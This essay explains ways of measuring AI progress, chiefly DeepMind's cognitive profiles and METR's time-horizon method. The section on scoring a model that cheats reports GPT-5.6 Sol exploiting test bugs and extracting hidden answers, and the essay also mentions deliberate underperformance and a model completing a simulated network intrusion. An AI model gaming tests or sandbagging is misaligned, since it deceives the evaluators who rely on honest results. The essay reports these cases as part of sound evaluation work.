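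DeepMind's researchers name three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. The first is task quality, since poorly written prompts or a narrow choice of tasks can make results uninformative. The second is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to. For example, an attention test written in difficult prose would also test reading. The third is randomness, since an AI system can perform very differently each time it does the same task, especially if the task has many steps. Repeating a test can reduce the effect of randomness, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong ability.

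The protocol sets no pass mark for AGI, but a system that lags behind people on even one faculty fails, because it can't match the generality of human intelligence.

### Tests from the Kaggle contest

DeepMind's researchers found that good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They ran a contest for new tests with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. According to the post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the prizes totaled $200,000, with submissions due by 16 April 2026 and results on 1 June.

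Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners on executive functions. Its co-creator, zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, once spent five game days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept retesting its other creatures until about turn 13, when the match-ups reversed.

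Five people tried the games and found them trivial. That is far too few people to place a system on a percentile, but if all five found the games easy, most adults probably would too. The failures therefore seem to be weaknesses relative to people.

That conclusion is harder to draw from another entrant's planning test. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to fill in staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 slots. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 against the best possible rota, which software can compute. The average across all models fell from 81.5 on small rotas to 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first overall, scored 100 on small rotas, 98.9 on medium ones and 53.8 on large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall, but its score of 47.6 on large rotas was the second-highest among the top four.

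A score of 53.8 on Lothian's test is mediocre compared with a perfect answer, but it could be in the 99th percentile of DeepMind's sample of adults, because a person would have to fill in thousands of slots by hand. To include the test in a cognitive profile, somebody would have to give it to people under the same conditions.

Eros Innovation's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the company's researchers won one of the contest's four grand prizes with GAUGE, a test of metacognition. GAUGE assesses how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The researchers ran it on eight models, using questions on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

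### Does a human test work on a machine?

One of the speed tests in the Hendrycks battery is to compute 9 × 10 × 11. A person who does this quickly is likely to be good at other mental tasks too, which is a reason to include it, but a pocket calculator does it faster than any person and can do almost nothing else.

The main objection to both frameworks is that an AI system, like a calculator, might do well on one test of an ability and badly on others. Factor analysis groups tests by how scores vary among people, and AI systems acquire their skills very differently. Two tests that draw on a single ability in people may draw on unrelated abilities in a machine, or on memorised answers. GPT-5's profile gives some support to this objection. A person who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't remember anything from earlier in the day would be a rare neurological case, but the combination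 seems to be normal among AI models.

zxsimon raises a related doubt about prediction. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to professional success, while there is little such evidence for language models. The further a test is from the real task, the weaker the link becomes, and zxsimon concedes that Turn Bench is no exception.

#### Judging by results

DeepMind's researchers reply in part that their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. If a system plans a trip that fits the flights, it has planned a trip, whether or not anything inside it resembles human planning. This answers the charge that the tests attribute a human mind to a machine, but not the charge about prediction. People care about a reasoning score because they expect it to predict performance on problems outside the test, and evidence about how well human scores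 do this doesn't apply to machines.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by testing dozens of narrow abilities directly, so their total relies less on correlations between abilities. But the same problem arises within each ability, because nobody can test everything. Giving a person full marks for two sciences out of three is sensible because they could probably learn the third, but a system trained only on physics and chemistry textbooks might not be able to.

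The two groups also differ on workarounds. GPT-5 can appear to remember if its user keeps everything in one long conversation, because the model can reread the text. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong working memory to hide the lack of long-term storage. They add that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. DeepMind's researchers deliberately ignore the mechanism and assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Longer tests make these positions easier to reconcile. If the workaround fails after two weeks, a two-week test will detect the failure without testers having to look inside the system, though an hour-long test will miss it.

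#### Checking one test against another

A better reply to the objection is to validate the tests again on machines, for example by measuring an ability with two different methods and checking whether the results agree. A tester can measure confidence by asking a model how sure it is of an answer, but zxsimon suspects that the number may be a by-product of training with no effect on what the model does next. Another method is to make the model bet on its answer.

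Suppose the model wins $1 for a correct answer, loses $4 for a wrong one, and can decline to answer at no cost. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected winnings from answering are *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. If the model is trying to maximise its expected winnings, answering with a stated confidence of 60% is inconsistent. If a model's bets match its stated confidence over many questions, the two tests are probably measuring the same thing. If they don't match, at least one of the tests is invalid for that model, even if it works well on people. GAUGE also looks for this kind of mismatch.

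Low scores need checking too. According to zxsimon, a benchmark score reflects both what a model can do and how well the prompt brings it out, and a model might underperform deliberately. Reporting results over a range of prompts would reduce the prompt's influence. The harness also affects scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A zero for an ability is therefore good evidence of a weakness only if testers have tried seriously to get a better result.

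DeepMind's researchers say there are good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but that somebody still has to demonstrate it. The most useful evidence would come from real work, so a good study would score many models on all ten faculties and then give them long, realistic jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that many AI capabilities rise together as the computation used in pre-training increases, so a model's average score might predict its success fairly well by itself. Measuring the faculties separately would be worthwhile only if the separate scores improved on that prediction. For instance, a model with a low planning score should fail at jobs with many steps more often than its average would suggest.

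## Using the length of tasks as the measure of autonomy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests systems on whole pieces of work, so it doesn't have to list mental abilities. It measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People know what an hour or a week of work is, so a horizon is easy to turn into a level such as "can do a day's work". It also seems to bear on autonomy, since a manager could presumably leave a system unsupervised for longer if it can do a week's work than if it can do only ten minutes' work.

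### How the measurement works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Software scores every attempt.
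2. Time skilled people on the same tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it is a four-hour task.
3. Run the AI system, inside a harness, on each task six to eight times, and record each attempt as a pass or a fail. On a group of machine-learning research tasks that have no natural finishing point, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.
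4. Fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

P is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and P is one half whatever the slope. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty. The fitting software finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, so that a set of crossword puzzles, for example, doesn't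 dominate the result.

Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.5. Its chance of success is 62% on a six-hour task, 73% on a three-hour task and 38% on a 24-hour task. With the same horizon and a slope of 1, the chances are 73%, 88% and 27%. Two models with identical horizons can therefore differ a lot on the shorter tasks that make up most people's working day.

A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

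### From minutes to days

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and measured 14 models again. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
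| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR later corrected an error that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to about a quarter. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of just under 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

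Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds, and early 2025. Recent growth looks faster. In the January update, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days with the old tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, based on the slower trend with some allowance for acceleration. Opus 4.6 had reached half that horizon by February.

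Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a level had required a three-hour horizon, GPT-5 would have failed in December and passed in January. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. Forecasters can rely on the trend, but a claim that a particular model has reached a level depends on that model's horizon, which is less certain.

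On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that the exponential trend continues for some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information for the claims that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This third-hand figure deserves some caution, but it is in line with the earlier ones, since going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would be a doubling about every four months.

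The same update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Hours of work and hours of running

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. According to METR's page, a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work for 12 hours without help. An AI agent usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, because it types faster, looks up less, and often writes a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages. It might finish a 12-hour task in two hours.

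An agent can also run for a long time on a short task. One that checks a website every minute and sends an email when a flight's price drops could run unattended for a month, but a programmer could set this up in a few minutes. Similarly, METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier fixes.

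OpenAI's third stage, as its spokesperson described it to Bloomberg, is a system that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Taken literally, this refers to running time, so an agent that monitors flight prices for days might qualify, while an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon might not. OpenAI probably meant something closer to days of human work. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about these agents, so a criterion has to specify which one applies.

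Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of how an agent is designed, not how skilled it is, so neither quantity measures it. METR's test gives agents nobody to ask, so the horizon shows only how much they can do alone. A longer horizon makes it more reasonable to give an agent more autonomy, but it doesn't show how much autonomy the agent has.

### What the tasks leave out

Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in some other kind of office work. A software horizon alone is therefore not enough evidence to assign a system a level of *general* intelligence.

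The tasks are also tidier than most software work. Because a program scores the result, each task needs a clear definition of success. No task involves other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. The failures on judgment tasks in METR's November update suggest that the gap persists in much stronger models.

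The length of a task depends on who does it. METR times paid professionals who get the same instructions as the AI and start with no knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this by timing outside contractors and the code's maintainers on real problems from one of METR's own repositories. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. One maintainer fixed a bug in five minutes, while a contractor needed 81. The AI models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

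This affects how to compare METR's horizons with results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates how often its coding agents succeed on research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls smoothly with length, the 50% horizon on these tasks was about two or three hours in October, when METR's figure for the best models was reportedly about 40 hours.

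Much of this difference could come from whose working time each estimate uses. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take, and a newcomer needs 5 to 18 times as long, a three-hour task inside OpenAI would be a task of 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. That range includes 40 hours, although the multiplier comes from only a handful of problems in one repository. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that context doesn't fully explain the gap, because he finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times Google's. His comparison depends on estimated METR horizons for new models and on his own adjustments to OpenAI's data. Still, it would be a mistake to tell an employer that a model with a 40-hour horizon can do what an experienced employee does in a week.

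### At the edge of the task suite

A model's time horizon is least certain when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the test set, as the best models' horizons have been. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take eight hours or more and none takes over 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

In March, METR (2026) examined how much the results depend on its choices. When it left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because of five machine-learning research tasks, all rated at eight hours, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of them, training a small language model to chat, while Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. A model may have seen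 the answers to public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, the private-only figure is too low. But if a level required a horizon of eight hours, a working day, Opus 4.6 would reach it on the full set and miss it on the private tasks alone, mainly because of those five tasks.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. This seems too strong for the whole series, in which time horizons range from seconds to many hours and each model's result is based on far more than one task. But the criticism is fair for the longest time horizons, as the Opus 4.6 result illustrates.

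#### Measuring the people

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Its March analysis found that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that even a single measured time is often off by a factor of two or more. A task rated at eight hours could plausibly be a three-hour or twenty-hour task.

These rating errors can make models seem more capable than they are. Even if some ratings are too high and others too low, the highest-rated tasks will tend to be ones whose ratings are too high, so models that pass them will get too much credit. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding noise to its data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This suggested a horizon 25% to 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, though METR considers the method very uncertain.

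Counting only the people who succeed creates an opposite bias. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of METR's professionals succeeded. If someone gave up after six hours on a task that others finished in four, the task's rated length didn't increase, so some long tasks are harder than their ratings imply. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the professionals' own horizon, by the same method as for the models, and got about an hour and a half, even though METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. They think this is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Even so, it means that a model with an eight-hour horizon is better at METR's tasks, perhaps considerably, than a typical professional who has eight hours.

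#### Fitting the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting software, which had included a penalty for steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve stays higher on very long tasks, and with few such tasks to constrain the fit, it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

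Even the corrected method can give a model a shorter horizon for a strictly better record, which is a bad property in a pass mark. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Such failures are extremely unlikely under a logistic curve, so the software flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, which lengthens the horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

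METR tried several other reasonable curves, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Most of these results stayed within the existing confidence intervals, which are very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Someone deciding whether a system has reached a level could require the lower end of the interval to exceed the cut-off, so that a lucky estimate would not count as a pass. Under that rule, Opus 4.5, with its 320-minute estimate, would have qualified for a two-hour level but not a three-hour one.

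### Scoring a model that cheats

The widest disagreement over a single model's horizon has more to do with cheating than with curve fitting. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

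The horizon depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks.

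If cheating counts as failure, the horizon reflects how often the model does the job it was given, which matters most to a user. It may underestimate capability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer key, which is a real and worrying skill but not the one the task is meant to test.

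Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated can bias the estimate. It left METR with no usable data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the estimate relies more heavily on the tasks that remain. If models cheat more when they are stuck, which seems likely, it also removes many attempts that would otherwise have been honest failures.

Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a level claim, provided the tester also publishes how often the model cheated. A better but slower option is to repair the tasks and run them again. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could give the same model different time horizons even if they score cheating the same way. The criterion therefore needs to specify the instructions and the treatment of cheating in advance.

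### Where to put the cut-off

Somebody has to choose a threshold length to turn a time horizon into a level of autonomy. The logistic curve is smooth, so it has no point at which one kind of system turns into another. A day, a week and a month are natural units for people, who sleep, take weekends and receive salaries, but they have no particular significance for an AI system.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing one month, or 167 working hours. The first comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who defined a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task. He argued that it would have to be better than people at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees typically start to be useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might be able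 to learn how a company works as a new hire does.

Neither reason fits the measurement very well. Ngo's system outperforms people across economically valuable work, while a system with a 50% horizon of one month succeeds half the time on month-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts concern software and not Ngo's full definition. Their source on new employees gives a range of a few weeks to more than a year for settling in, which would justify a cut-off anywhere in that range. METR also chooses tasks that need little background knowledge. Completing such a task, even a month-long one, wouldn't show that a system can pick up a company's habits and priorities, which is much of what a new employee spends the first month doing.

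The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has reduced a much longer cut-off from three years to one year. This is the horizon it requires for an "automated coder", a system that could take over the programming at an AI company. Three years is about 1.6 doublings longer than one year, so if horizons double every four months, the change brings the forecast arrival date forward by only about six months. But a threefold change in the pass mark could easily reverse a tester's verdict on a particular model.

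GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how the choice of cut-off and the treatment of cheating interact:

| Cut-off | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One working week (40 hours) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One working month (167 hours) | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Even the pass in the top left is uncertain, because the lower end of that confidence interval is five hours. The verdicts for the week and the month are also weak because no task in the set was that long, so METR would have been awarding a level for work it had never tested the model on.

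Testing a one-month level directly, with 30 tasks and three people per task, would require about 15,000 hours of work for the human timings alone, six times as many as Kwa and colleagues collected for their entire paper. The test would also take at least a month, and the developer might release another model in that time. Such a test could be needed soon. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really was about 40 hours in September 2026, and horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models will reach 167 hours, or one month of work, around May 2027.

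A cut-off is easier to defend if it comes from how people will use the system. If a manager wants to assign an agent tasks on Monday and review its work on Friday, a reasonable minimum horizon is one working week, measured by how long the manager's own staff would take on tasks like theirs. But the manager would be unlikely to accept a system that fails half of the week's assignments, so the cut-off needs a success rate as well as a task length.

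## Choosing the success rate that counts as being able

An AI system that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so a tester has to say what success rate counts as being able to do the task. People can leave this unsaid in conversation, where being able to make a basketball shot might mean having once sunk one from the halfway line or, in a stronger sense, sinking nine free throws out of ten.

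Whether an AI system counts as able to do a task can depend on whether it has to succeed once or every time. METR's early results for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that it had about a 43% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person eight hours. If attempts are independent, the model would complete such a task at least once in five attempts 94% of the time, and on all five attempts less than 2% of the time.

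### From 50% to 99% on one curve

The 43% comes from METR's older set of 170 tasks. On that set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's logistic curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon and the slope, so these two figures determine the whole curve.

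For any success rate P, the curve's formula rearranges to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *b* × *n*

where *b* is the slope and *n* is how many times the 50% horizon has to be halved to reach the length of the task. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. Getting from 289 minutes down to 27 takes log₂(289/27) = 3.42 halvings, so *b* is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e^(0.73 × 0.405)), or 43%. At 99%, the left side is ln 99, or 4.595, which takes 11.3 halvings, and 289 minutes halved 11.3 times is about seven seconds.

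| Required success rate | Longest task on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested up to early 2025. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models. Opus 4.5 would therefore have counted as a big advance under a level defined at 50%, but as almost no advance under one defined at 80%.

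### Why the seven seconds can't be trusted

The 99% horizon is extrapolated from the curve far beyond what the data can support, where small errors in the success rate become large errors in task length. With Opus 4.5's slope, misjudging the success rate by one percentage point changes the 50% horizon by about 7%, but it changes the 99% horizon by more than a factor of three.

One or two broken tasks could cause an error of that size. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, and on 94% of tasks that take 16 minutes to about an hour. If the 2% failure rate on the short tasks comes from flawed tasks or random slips, even shorter tasks won't remove it, and the model won't reach 99% success at any task length.

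The shape of the curve is also uncertain this far out. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but followed that curve, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes, 37 times the logistic estimate.

Similar doubts apply to the 80% horizon. A forum page by Adams relays a remark, apparently from Kwa, that 20% and 80% horizons are "kind of fake" because a curve with two parameters can't fit its two ends separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything.

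Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 newer tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes elsewhere. A model that succeeds around 80% of the time on tasks in that range could therefore have an 80% horizon almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is in this range.

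Critics and METR disagree about whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which METR's method doesn't, and concludes that the horizons are about ten times too long. But when METR tried changes to its own method, they often lengthened the 80% horizons of recent models.

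### Marcus against the 50% bar

When METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some commentators said the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it had done so only at an arbitrary and low success rate. He argued that METR's existing tasks would still be hard enough at an 80% success rate, and harder still at 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address it.

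METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to time people on. The results would also depend much more on METR's choices of method and on any broken tasks. A 50% horizon is far easier to estimate because 100 attempts at that success rate produce about 50 successes and 50 failures, compared with about one failure at 99%.

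METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. This is a good answer for forecasting, where the rate of growth matters most, but a weaker one for deciding whether a particular model has reached a level. A model's 80% horizon doesn't always keep pace with its 50% horizon, as with Opus 4.5. Marcus is also right that nobody has shown the trend at 95% or 99%.

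Requiring a higher success rate wouldn't answer Marcus's other objection, which is about the choice of tasks. In his earlier article *The latest AI scaling graph*, he argued that one could assemble two reasonable sets of questions, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. A success rate, whether 50% or 99%, means something only for a stated set of tasks.

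### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a tester wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system succeeds at least 80% of the time. If its true rate were exactly 80%, it would succeed 14 times in a row with probability 0.8^14, or 4.4%. That is below 5%, so 14 straight successes are enough, while 13 aren't. To show a success rate of at least 99%, the tester needs 299 straight successes, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. A single failure makes either test much longer.

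| Claim | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimums, and a system that only slightly exceeds the bar will usually fail. A system with a true success rate of 85% has a 10% chance of 14 straight successes, and even at 95% the chance is only 49%. To demonstrate 80%, a developer needs either a much better system or a longer test. The tester also needs to fix the number of runs in advance, because if the developer may repeat the 14-run test until the system passes, a system at exactly 80% has a 59% chance of passing within 20 tries.

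The runs also have to cover the work the claim is about. Succeeding 299 times at one task is evidence about that task. To claim 99% across a class of work, the tester needs 299 different tasks drawn at random from that class, and METR's newer set has only 228. METR gives an agent six runs at each task, so a perfect record on one task supports only a claim of at least 61% for that task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older set had 14 tasks of between one and four hours. Passing all 14 would have been just enough to support a claim of 80% for tasks of that length.

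### One success, average success, every success

There are three common ways to measure success when a system has *k* attempts at a task. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The average success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, these equal 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, *p* and *p*^*k*, respectively.

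Two agents with the same average can differ on the other two measures. Suppose each attempts ten tasks five times and succeeds on 60% of attempts. The first always completes six of the tasks and never completes the other four, while the second has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task.

| Measure, five attempts | Specialist | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 60% | 99% |
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
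| Success every time | 60% | 8% |

An employer would usually prefer the specialist, because a few trials show which six tasks it can do. Someone who can recognise a right answer on sight and will pay for extra attempts would prefer the gambler. Real systems behave like a mixture of the two, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks near its time horizon.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of consistency in 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They gave each model five attempts at 165 general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and handling files, and at 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark because an earlier study had found errors in them. For each task, they took the observed success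 rate *p*, computed (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results. A task that a model always or never completes scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0. The specialist would score 1, and a gambler that succeeded on exactly three of five attempts at every task would score 0.04.

Consistency was low in every model, and the newest models weren't reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a claim that a system has reached a given level needs both success and consistency, which pass^*k* combines in one number.

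### A low bar for danger

Some levels are meant to warn of danger. For example, a government may want to know whether a model can break into a company's network, so that the developer can restrict access to the model. For this purpose, a success rate far below 50% is alarming.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

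Mythos Preview would fail a test that required 50% success on this task. Yet an attacker who can afford ten attempts, each with a 30% chance, has a 97% chance of at least one success, and one success gives them the network. The attacker doesn't need a human to check the work, because it is obvious whether they control the network. Pass@*k* is therefore the right measure for this kind of danger, with *k* set to the number of attempts an attacker could afford. If *k* is ten, a 7% success rate per attempt gives an even chance of a successful attack.

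The argument depends on failed attempts having little consequence for the attacker. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert security staff, who would make later attempts harder. If an attacker gets only one attempt before the defenders respond, the average success rate is the relevant number. The danger threshold should still be low because of the harm a single success could do, but the case for a low threshold is weaker.

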